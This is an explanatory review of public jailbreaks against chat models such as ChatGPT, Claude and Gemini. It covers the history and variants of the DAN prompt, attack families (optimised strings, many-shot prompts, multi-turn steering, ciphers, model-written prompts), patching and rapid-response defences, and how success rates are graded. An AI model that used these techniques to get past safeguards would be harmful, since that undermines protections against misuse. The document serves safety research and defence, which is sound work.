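# Public jailbreaks of frontier chat models: what gets patched, what persists and whether the supply is shrinking

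## What jailbreaks, patches and persistence are

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that it answers a request it would otherwise decline. Developers train and filter large language models, the systems behind chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, to decline some requests, such as requests for help with weapons or computer crime. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT have spread on social media since OpenAI released it in late 2022. Public jailbreaks are the ones that anyone can find online and reuse. Developers patch them, and users post new ones. Whether the supply of reusable jailbreaks is shrinking depends a good deal on what one counts.

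*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early formal definition. Given a prompt P that asks for something the developer trained the model to refuse, a jailbreak attack submits an altered prompt P′ to get an on-topic answer to P. The attacker works through a chat interface and cannot see the model's parameters, but can choose P′ based on earlier replies. Wei and colleagues marked each attempt as refused, answered or unclear, and did not grade the answers for accuracy. They also distinguished jailbreaks, which draw out something the model can do, from the older "adversarial examples" of machine learning, which are inputs that cause a model to make an error. People share jailbreaks because the same readable wrapper often works for many different requests.

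### Where the safeguards sit

In pretraining, a chat model learns to predict text by training on an enormous and varied collection of it. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and, through refusal training, to decline harmful ones. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, so its effects are part of the model itself. Most other safeguards are part of the service around the model. A company that hosts its own model can add them, but the publisher of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, cannot make users keep them.

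System instructions are standing text that the operator places before the conversation, and the model gives them more weight than it gives a user's message. This can help an attacker who is able to write them. Wei and colleagues tested a popular role-play jailbreak on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2023. GPT-4 answered none of the harmful requests when the jailbreak was a user message, but answered 53 per cent of them when it was the system instruction.

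Safety classifiers detect and block requests and answers that look harmful. An input classifier checks the request, while an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) combined the two, and a later Anthropic design checks the request and answer together. Every classifier also blocks some harmless requests (false positives), and the developer chooses how many to tolerate.

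A detector can also be built into the model. As a model produces each word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a small "probe" can learn which patterns in them go with harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a probe needs almost no extra computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway. OpenAI is also developing classifiers of this kind, according to Kumari's *Explained* (Business Standard, November 2026).

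Account monitoring is slower. The developer looks through stored conversations for signs of misuse and can close an account or study a new attack. Anthropic's June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, about one of its newest models, gives such monitoring as the reason for keeping customers' data for 30 days.

A working jailbreak has to get through every layer that acts during the conversation. If it disguises the request, the disguise must hide the request from the input classifier but still let the model understand it, and the answer must also get past the output classifier. So a prompt that defeats refusal training in a laboratory test may fail against the product people use.

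### Why refusal training can fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, one of which they named competing objectives. Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. These goals are usually compatible. An attacker looks for a prompt where they conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or continuing the text in an improbable way.

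The conflict is already there in the training objective. Wei and colleagues take the example of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 builds. Schematically, its training maximises

reward − β × (distance from the base model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text),

where the reward stands for answers that people prefer, and β and γ set how much the other two terms count. No setting of the weights makes safety the only goal unless both are zero and the reward measures nothing else. A larger model trained on the same objective inherits the same trade-off.

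To test the idea, they built attacks that constrain the form of the answer, then ran controls with the crucial instruction made harmless or reversed. The test set held 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards in order to find and fix weaknesses). GPT-4 answered 22 per cent of the requests under one attack and 6 per cent under its control, and 25 per cent under another attack and none under its control. These are differences of only five and eight requests, so the exact sizes deserve little weight, but both are in the predicted direction.

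The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, including odd formats, codes and rarely used languages, so a model can often follow a request in one of these forms without having learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues showed this with a common text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, mostly could not read the encoded requests, and 91 per cent of its replies were unclear, while only 3 per cent were harmful answers. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34 per cent. Popular role-play prompts worked better on the weaker model, so greater scale had removed some vulnerabilities but introduced others.

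They concluded that scale alone would fix neither cause, and that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they guard, since a filter cannot flag a message it cannot decode. Later evidence fits the point about scale. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports on tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Scores on capability benchmarks barely predicted resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, about a tenth of the variation), and Davies attributed the improvements in some models to engineering effort. The result is also mild evidence against the gloomier reading of the 2023 paper, that bigger models would become easier to break.

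The two causes remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could confirm them only indirectly because they had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a prominent explanation for failures that are still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims empirical support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques the target model resists individually. This evidence is suggestive, but a successful combination doesn't show which cause was responsible if it exploits both, as the strongest attacks in Wei and colleagues' 2023 paper did.

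### Patches and persistence

A patch is any change by the developer that stops a known jailbreak, whether by retraining the model, adding or retraining a filter, or limiting who has access. The word comes from software, where a programmer can often find and replace the faulty lines, but a jailbreak can seldom be traced to particular lines of code. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. The same post describes a typical patch. After one jailbreak was reported, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

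How long a jailbreak survives its patch is its persistence, and people use the word for three things.

In the weakest sense, a jailbreak persists if its prompt is still online, but that is almost no evidence that it works. In April 2023 Wei and colleagues took four of the top-ranked prompts from jailbreakchat.com, a site where users posted and voted on jailbreaks. One of the four failed to get either GPT-4 or Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time, to answer any harmful request.

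In a stronger sense, a jailbreak persists if its exact wording still works. Anyone can check this by sending the same text again, preferably many times, since a model's replies vary. The result applies only to the model version tested, and a prompt that no longer works on Claude may still work on a competitor's model.

In the third sense, a jailbreak persists if its mechanism still works in new wording. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) rely on this sense to build their tests in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the non-profit FAR.AI. They collect techniques from papers, code repositories and forums, then mostly rewrite them, because they expect developers to have patched any exact prompt that circulates widely. They assume this and did not set out to measure it. Testing whether a mechanism persists is harder than testing whether a wording does, because somebody has to rewrite the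 prompt, and a failure may only mean that they rewrote it badly.

Claude v1.3 shows how much blocking a jailbreak's wording can differ from blocking its mechanism. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and the copied forum prompts almost never worked on it. (Wei and colleagues' text gives their success rate as 0 per cent, but their results table lists one of the four at 9 per cent.) Claude refused even a harmless question in the same role-play wrapping, so it had learned to reject the role play as well as the harmful request. Yet at least one of the study's 28 attacks worked for each of the 32 harmful requests, so testing only the forum prompts would have wrongly suggested that the model was nearly secure.

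Attacks can also be static, sending fixed prompts, or dynamic, adapting to the target's responses. A patch against a fixed prompt stops it from working for others who copy it, but does less against a person or program that keeps searching for another way in. Wei and colleagues' attacker did this on a small scale, with 28 methods to choose from.

### When six answers out of eight are enough

Jailbreaks differ in breadth as well as in lifespan. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues explain that universal jailbreaks worry developers most because of uplift, meaning how much further a model takes a user than the tools the user already has. A non-expert carrying out a complicated scientific process needs detailed help at many steps, and the help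 has to be reliable because he cannot check it himself. He therefore gets little use from a jailbreak that works on one question and fails on the next.

The number of questions that counts as "most" varies between studies, and sometimes within a study. For example, a method that gets detailed answers to six of eight test questions might meet the threshold in one study but not in another.

| Bar | Where it comes from | Verdict on 6 of 8 |
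|---|---|---|
| A majority of questions | Cunningham and colleagues, general definition | Universal |
| More than five of eight | Cunningham and colleagues, main measure | "High-risk vulnerability" |
| At least 75 per cent | Timm and colleagues, methodology | Universal |
| Above 75 per cent | Timm and colleagues, summary of results | Not universal |
| All eight questions | Cunningham and colleagues, headline result | Not universal |

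Six of eight is exactly 75 per cent, so the verdict under the FAR.AI report depends on which of its two phrasings one follows. In practice, the report's final test uses 72 requests per domain, so the borderline there is 54 answers. Sharma and colleagues originally asked for the "vast majority" of queries, and it is unclear whether six of eight qualifies. Cunningham and colleagues restate that requirement as a majority.

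Cunningham and colleagues report that in about 1,700 hours of red-teaming against their final system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions. The summary that testers found no universal jailbreak is accurate by the strictest standard, but the one attack that got past five questions would count as one under the definition in the paper's footnote.

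How each answer is graded matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues grade answers against a checklist written for each question, and count an answer as a success if it earns at least half the marks that the same model earns without safeguards. If the model covers ten items without safeguards, a jailbroken answer must cover at least five to pass. Any on-topic answer would have passed under the 2023 scheme of Wei and colleagues, so six answers with little detail could all count as successes under that scheme and all fail under the checklist.

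Some definitions instead measure breadth across categories of harmful request. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks as techniques that work across a range of these categories. Full answers to eight chemistry questions would not show whether a method does that.

### What "fewer jailbreaks" can mean

The claim that jailbreaks are becoming scarce conflates three kinds of decline. One is that fewer old prompts work, which a tester can check by copying prompts from a forum, sending them to a current model and counting the successes. Claude v1.3 already appeared to do well on this test in 2023.

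A shrinking supply can also mean that new jailbreaks take longer to find. The AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, and its experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. The comparison covers only one pair of models, in one of the most heavily defended domains. The Institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

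A shrinking supply can also mean that fewer jailbreaks are made public, which may have little to do with how well the models resist them. Wei and colleagues left out the exact prompts for their strongest attacks. Timm and colleagues published a redacted report and offer the full one to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers. Gleave notes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties that pay outsiders to report jailbreaks that yield information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A finder who takes the bounty has less reason to post the prompt on a forum, so fewer jailbreaks can appear there even if they still take little time to find.

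Even scales built to rate jailbreaks can fail to separate these meanings. Anthropic's 2026 draft severity framework scores how easily an attacker could obtain a technique. It gives the same lowest score to a technique that takes months of specialist work and to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

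## 2022–2023: prompts shared on forums and the first fixes

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users got past its safeguards the same day. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected several methods that people had found by that evening. Fixes followed within days. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, a forum post from about a week later, describes a method that worked on 4 December but then began to produce a refusal, although another way to get the same result still worked.

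### How DAN spread

The best-known jailbreak of the period was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a prompt instructing ChatGPT to role-play as a chatbot with no rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits it to Walker, a 22-year-old college student who posted it on Reddit in December 2022. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits a different Reddit user with the first guide to making a DAN, dated 15 December.

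Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working, so they changed the wording until it worked again and posted the result under a new number. Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0 to 16 December, DAN 3.0 to 9 January 2023 and DAN 5.0 to 4 February. Vice's Motherboard reported that DAN 6.0 and a shorter version followed on 7 February, and that OpenAI seemed to have added more filters by then. Users noticed that certain words in the prompt made ChatGPT drop the character, and took them out. When asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough, DAN 5.0 turned the role play into a game with penalties for refusing.

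DAN 5.0 went viral but was never very reliable. CNBC tried it and found it worked only sporadically, according to Security Today's *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023). When Motherboard tried a DAN prompt, ChatGPT accepted the role but refused the requests in character.

Using these prompts took no skill, since each was a template that anyone could paste into ChatGPT and complete with their own question. They were also easy to find. Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student, set up Jailbreak Chat, the site where Wei and colleagues got their forum prompts. As Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums, and a newcomer only had to pick one with a lot of votes.

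Writing a new jailbreak prompt didn't take much expertise. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) sorted 78 prompts from the site and found that 76 used some form of pretending. They attributed this to role-play prompts being easy to write, since they only have to change the setting of the conversation. The rarer kinds required some knowledge of computing or a second language.

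### What 1,405 prompts looked like

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compiled the fullest record of the period in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They classed 1,405 of these, about 9 per cent, as jailbreaks.

The researchers relied mainly on users' own labels to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. On general forums, a post counted if it carried a tag such as "jailbreak" or "bypass", and on forums and sites devoted to jailbreaking, every prompt counted. The researchers manually checked the prompts they extracted from Reddit and Discord. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.925). The total of 1,405 therefore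 includes every prompt that people presented as a jailbreak, whether or not it worked.

Shen and colleagues next counted the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into every other, and grouped the near-copies. This gave 131 groups of similar prompts, which they call "communities". About 91 per cent of the groups held fewer than nine prompts, and on average these small groups came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days.

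Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, and 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. The most active account, on Discord, posted 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted its jailbreaks to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

New families of jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, the websites supplied about three-quarters of the jailbreak prompts in the data. One family that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The researchers found its users asking one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. Even in 2023, a count of public prompts could therefore miss some of those in use.

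### How well the prompts worked

Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy forbade. They took five prompts from each of the 11 larger families and asked every question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 queries per model (13 × 30 × 5 × 55). They used ChatGLM, a small open-weight model, to classify whether each reply answered the question, regardless of whether the answer was correct. Its labels matched human labels for about 90 per cent of a sample of 400 replies. ChatGLM was also one of the six models tested, so it classified its own replies too.

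The best success rates were 99.8 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 99.9 per cent on GPT-4, and five of the 55 prompts exceeded 95 per cent on both. The average over all 55 was 68.5 per cent on each model. That average overstates the jailbreaks' effect, because GPT-3.5 answered 41 per cent of the questions without one. For example, OpenAI's policy covered political lobbying as well as malware, and GPT-3.5 answered 97 per cent of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak. The questions about illegal activity are a better test, because GPT-3.5 answered only 5 per cent of them without a jailbreak. It answered 52 per cent with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best.

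The paper also reports that the earliest of the five strongest prompts had persisted online for over 240 days. This figure measures only how long the prompt stayed online, the weakest sense of persistence, though some later accounts misreport it as the time before OpenAI patched the prompt. Shen and colleagues tested whether prompts still worked on just three dated versions of GPT-3.5, so they could not have measured how many days a prompt kept working.

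### The same prompts, months later

Those three versions date from March, June and November 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) similarly compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used AIM, another role-play prompt, which had the most votes on Jailbreak Chat. They asked each version 100 sensitive questions, with and without the prompt, and labelled the replies by hand.

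| Share of questions answered (per cent) | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with AIM (Chen and colleagues) | 78 | 31 | not tested |
| GPT-4, plain question (Chen and colleagues) | 21 | 5 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 with AIM (Chen and colleagues) | 100 | 96 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, plain question (Chen and colleagues) | 2 | 8 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, average of 55 prompts (Shen and colleagues) | 68.5 | 67.1 | 10.3 |
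| GPT-3.5, best success rate (Shen and colleagues) | 99.8 | 99.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-3.5, plain question (Shen and colleagues) | 41.0 | 41.3 | 41.6 |

The two studies used different questions and graders, but both found that jailbreaks worked about as well on GPT-3.5 in June as in March. On GPT-4, the success rate of the most popular public jailbreak fell by more than half over the same three months. A prompt that OpenAI had largely blocked on GPT-4 could still work almost every time on GPT-3.5, which it also ran.

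A patch may not explain all of the fall in AIM's success on GPT-4. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 had become much worse at following instructions in general. It put its answer in a requested format 99.5 per cent of the time in March and 0.5 per cent in June. AIM is an elaborate set of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely may be harder to jailbreak even if nobody intended that. But GPT-4 also answered fewer of the questions asked without AIM, which suggests that OpenAI had made it stricter as well.

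The decline on GPT-3.5 seems to have continued. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) reports that, over repeated tests, all but one of the attack methods became less effective on GPT-3.5, while results on GPT-4 were steadier. OpenAI often made such changes without release notes, so outsiders could detect them only by retesting.

### What the first fixes changed

OpenAI said little about its fixes, so outsiders had to work out the rest from ChatGPT's behaviour. It declined to comment on DAN to the Washington Post and Motherboard, although its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the Post in December 2022 that it was updating ChatGPT's model every week. A spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI learned from how people used its models, and that it would warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking its rules. It was also considering a bounty programme.

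The November results are the best clue to what OpenAI changed. GPT-3.5 answered plain questions as often as before, so OpenAI had not made it stricter about the subjects themselves. But it answered only 10 per cent of questions asked with a well-known jailbreak prompt, against 42 per cent of those asked without one. It also refused harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, when Shen and colleagues asked them using the failed prompts. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak attempts. Whatever the change was, GPT-3.5 was now reacting to the jailbreak text, much as Claude v1.3 had.

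The safeguard also stopped many less famous prompts. Among 129 prompts that Shen and colleagues tested from the smaller families, the average success rate fell from 64 to 16 per cent, though three still worked more than 80 per cent of the time. The safeguard still depended on wording, and small automatic changes to the text raised the best success rate from 48 per cent to as much as 86. The average recovered only to 39 per cent, so the fix kept a good part of its effect against reworded prompts.

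Blocking the mechanism would have meant blocking role play, which many people use for harmless reasons. When Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts for games and stories. A filter broad enough to catch every version of DAN would therefore produce many false positives, while a narrower one would miss new characters and stories, which users can keep inventing. Filtering the wrapper also did not remove the competing objectives that the role play exploited.

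Liu and colleagues tried to put numbers on the cycle of fix and rewording. They made 200 attempts with each of four versions of DAN, asking 40 questions five times:

| Version | Successes out of 200 |
|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | 93 |
| DAN 7.0 | 196 |
| DAN 8.6 | 197 |
| DAN 9.0 | 200 |

They attribute DAN 5.0's low score to OpenAI having begun to ban the older patterns. That is plausible, but they tested all four versions in the same study, so the table doesn't show how well DAN 5.0 worked when it was new. The press tests from February suggest that it had always been unreliable. The scores also overstate how well the prompts worked, because ten of the 40 questions concerned political campaigning and government decisions, which ChatGPT answered every time whichever prompt they used. Excluding those 50 attempts, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150, or 29 per cent, and DAN 9.0 in all 150. The newer wording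 clearly worked better by the spring of 2023, even if patching explains only part of the gap.

GPT-4 resisted the site's prompts only somewhat better than GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues' counts work out to success rates of 87 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 75 per cent on GPT-4 across all 78 prompts. (Their text gives 87 per cent for GPT-4, apparently by mistake.) Without the same two unrestricted subjects, the rates fall to 83 and 66 per cent.

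Users also responded to updates by writing longer prompts. Shen and colleagues found that the average length of a jailbreak prompt peaked in June, September and November 2023, the months in which OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. The extra text may not have helped much, since they found no statistically significant link between length and success. The original DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023, which they tentatively attributed to continued patching.

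### DAN on later models

These results are old and reveal little about the leading chat models of 2025 and 2026, for which there is hardly any direct evidence. The closest evidence comes from smaller models. *ForgeDAN* (2025) reports that hand-written DAN prompts succeeded 24 per cent of the time on Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google, and 41 per cent of the time on another small model, TranSpec-13B. An automated method reached 98 per cent on Gemma. The hand-written prompts would probably do worse on ChatGPT or Claude, which have further safeguards around the model.

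*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) still includes DAN and AIM among its methods, but researchers often keep old attacks for comparison, so this doesn't show that the prompts still work. The November 2023 results lend some support to Timm and colleagues' assumption that developers have patched prompts this famous, though not every rewording of them.

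## 2023–2024: research attacks and fixes for whole families

Most forum prompts of 2022 and 2023 were role plays that people wrote by hand. From mid-2023, researchers published other kinds of jailbreak, including programs that write new prompts. Blocking one prompt does little against a program that can produce another, so researchers also looked for fixes that would cover a whole family of attacks, meaning all prompts that rely on the same mechanism.

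### Families beyond role play

One family of attacks uses text optimised by a program. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) attached a short string to a request and used a program to change the string until the model agreed to answer. They looked for a single string that would work with any request. The program uses a model's parameters to work out which changes help, so it runs on open-weight models, but some of the strings also worked on closed ones. The search is slow, taking 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) for a string of 20 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

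These strings often look like gibberish, so a filter that rejects very improbable text can catch many of them. Developers can also train a model to refuse requests that contain them. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues found that two versions of the attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on OpenAI's newer GPT-4o or on Llama-3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They suspected that developers had trained the newer models against it. Readable prompts remain a problem because a filter for improbable text does not stop them.

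Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. Language models tend to continue patterns in the prompt, and enough examples can outweigh refusal training. But the examples are openly harmful text, and Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, found that an input classifier blocked the basic version every time. They had to modify the attack to include it in their tests, and even then it never worked on GPT-4o. Training the weakness away entirely would probably make these models less useful, since part of their usefulness comes from learning from examples in the prompt.

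Other attacks spread the request over several turns. The attacker, often a second language model, opens with a harmless question and moves towards the forbidden subject. A classifier that reads one message at a time can miss this, so the developer has to screen the whole conversation or the answers. But students and journalists also move from general questions to specific ones, and there may be no obvious point where an ordinary conversation becomes an attack.

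Attacks in the last family hide the request in a code or an uncommon language, which exploits the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described. Developers can train a model to refuse in more languages and codes, or decode a message before screening it. Text in a cipher is also easy to spot. But nobody can list every possible code, and blocking all encoded text would produce false positives because programmers often have good reasons to send it.

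Researchers also had one language model write jailbreaks for another and revise them after each refusal. The resulting prompts are usually readable prose using familiar devices such as fiction and persuasion. The method adds few new mechanisms, but it automates the rewording that forum users had been doing by hand.

### Four levels of repair

A developer who learns of a new jailbreak can repair the system narrowly or broadly.

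| Repair | What it stops | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the exact text | Copies of a known prompt | Rewordings | Constant searching for new prompts |
| Train on variants of the text | Many rewordings of the same attack | Versions unlike the variants | Retraining for each new attack, some false positives |
| Train on the family | Many new prompts that use the same mechanism | Other families | Refusals of harmless requests in a similar form |
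| Screen the whole system | Harmful requests and answers, whatever the method | Content in a disguise that the screen cannot read | Extra computing for every conversation, some false positives |

Developers can block the exact text of a jailbreak quickly, and doing so rarely affects other users. They can widen the block by searching for a pattern of words, but the next author may leave out whatever the pattern matches.

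Training against a whole family of attacks takes more work, because the developer needs many examples that share only the mechanism. If the examples are too alike, the model may learn to refuse requests in their shared style, as Claude v1.3 had with role play. The developer can avoid this by adding harmless requests in the same style to the training data.

Screening the whole system can stop a jailbreak that nobody has seen before, because the classifier looks for harmful content and does not have to recognise the method. But the screening affects every user. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers increased computing by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic, which limited its practical use.

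### From one example to a thousand

Peng and colleagues ran the most detailed test of the second level, training on variants. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each one along with its close variants. They did not try to build a system that nobody could jailbreak, because others had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release.

The researchers chose six attack strategies, including many-shot prompts, gradual steering and ciphers. For each, they prepared a basic version and a variant left out of the defence's training, such as the same attack with a different cipher. They ran every attack on 100 harmful requests, using different requests for training and testing. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind an input classifier.

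The defence starts from one successful example of each strategy. Another language model summarises how the example works, then writes imitations that ask for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues call this step "proliferation" and attempted it 1,000 times for each strategy. Some imitations failed, including one that lost the harmful purpose and asked how to build a household warning device.

Peng and colleagues next retrained the input classifier on the imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. They then adjusted the classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a prompt, so that it would refuse about as many requests in the training data as before. Without this adjustment, the classifier might have stopped more attacks only because it blocked more prompts of every kind.

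With one example per strategy, the average success rate fell by 99.6 per cent on the basic versions and 93.6 per cent on the unseen variants. An attack that had worked 500 times in 1,000 would now work about twice in its basic version and 32 times as a variant. The drop on the variants matters more, because people usually change a jailbreak once they find it has stopped working.

Training on more imitations made a large difference. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded 12 per cent of the time, averaged over basic versions and variants. With the full set of imitations, the rate was about 1.3 per cent. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, but less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest reduced the success rate by about 40 per cent, and the improvement was uneven.

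The study also compared retraining with blocking text patterns. A language model wrote search patterns from the same examples and imitations, and checked that they did not match a set of harmless prompts. After one example, the patterns cut the success rate of the basic versions more than 15-fold. They lost far more of their effect on the variants than the retrained classifier did, as expected, because they depend on wording.

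Some test conditions favoured the defence. Peng and colleagues designed the variants themselves, whereas a real attacker could test new versions against the retrained classifier and keep the ones that worked. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to get around it. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, where Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among 520. The test requests may therefore closely resemble the training requests, even when they are not identical.

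The increase in false positives is also uncertain. The retrained classifier only slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts, but the test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts. Peng and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the good result. Refusals might be more common for kinds of harmless request that the collection does not cover.

The approach also depends on the developer finding out about the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a later review can detect harmful answers that the system cannot detect in time to stop. A jailbreak that a small group keeps private and uses rarely may escape that review, which leaves the developer with no example to imitate. If a single answer could do serious harm, even a quick repair comes too late. Rapid response works better against misuse that takes many exchanges, or against attackers who try a jailbreak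 on minor requests first.

### Why published success rates were too high

A jailbreak's reported success rate depends on what counts as success, and early tests often used a very lenient definition. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This rule counts nonsense as a success. It can also count a full answer as a failure, because the list includes "illegal", a word that such an answer might use.

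Souly and colleagues found that existing collections of test questions included some that models would answer without a jailbreak and some that nobody could answer. One of their examples, from the questions Shen and colleagues had used to test forum prompts, asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but gives no symptoms.

Souly and colleagues therefore assembled 313 requests that models from the major developers refused. They chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that graders could tell a good answer from a bad one. A language model then grades each reply by the formula

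score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply that is neither specific nor convincing.

To check the grader, they paid five people to rate 1,361 replies and took the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.48 on average, while the new grader overrated them by 0.01. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search's ranking of jailbreak methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to place the better jailbreaks below the worse ones.

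Souly and colleagues then tried 37 published jailbreak methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B. Only two methods averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o, and most scored far below that. The most effective methods used one language model to write prompts for another. When the researchers tried to reproduce a much-cited claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43 per cent of the time, they got mostly empty or incoherent answers.

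If an attacker tried all 37 methods on each request and kept the best answer, the average score would be at least 0.95 on every model. This probably overstates the real danger, because picking the highest of 37 scores also picks up the grader's mistakes, and an attacker without expertise may be unable to tell which answer is best. Still, it shows that a persistent person may be able to jailbreak a model even when published methods have a low average score against it.

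### Jailbroken models give worse answers

Jailbreaks can make a model less competent, which explains part of the gap between claims and re-tests. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, an open-weight model trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, any fall in the quality of its answers must come from the jailbreak. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions wrapped in the same jailbreaks. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most.

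Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss using questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse mathematics or biology, jailbroke them and marked the results. They define the jailbreak tax as

(accuracy without safeguards − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy without safeguards,

where the accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model did not refuse. Llama-3.1 70B, for example, normally gets 93.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems right. The most damaging attack on it carried a tax of 91 per cent, which would leave it with about 8 per cent right.

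The wrong answers can look competent. In one problem about the difference between two workers' pay, the correct answer was 20 kilograms of goods. After a jailbreak, the model showed detailed working but made a mistake in an intermediate step and answered 7. A user who could not do the calculation would have had no sign that the answer was wrong.

The tax varied widely among the eight attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested, and attacks with higher success rates did not reliably have a lower tax. Many-shot prompts largely preserved accuracy but got past the safeguards on less than 20 per cent of the biology questions in one test. For most attacks, the tax was about the same for larger and smaller models, and it was not clearly higher on harder mathematics. Some of these models had only an artificial refusal rule, so the researchers also reworded problems to include harmful themes that would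 trigger the existing safeguards of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Two attacks got answers more than 99 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent.

A method in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt was among the best in Souly and colleagues' test, yet it had the highest tax on the school mathematics problems. This apparent conflict may arise because their grader rates how specific and convincing an answer is without comparing it to a known solution, so a wrong answer can still score well. Their requests also needed only information that is easy to find, which required less reasoning than a chain of calculations.

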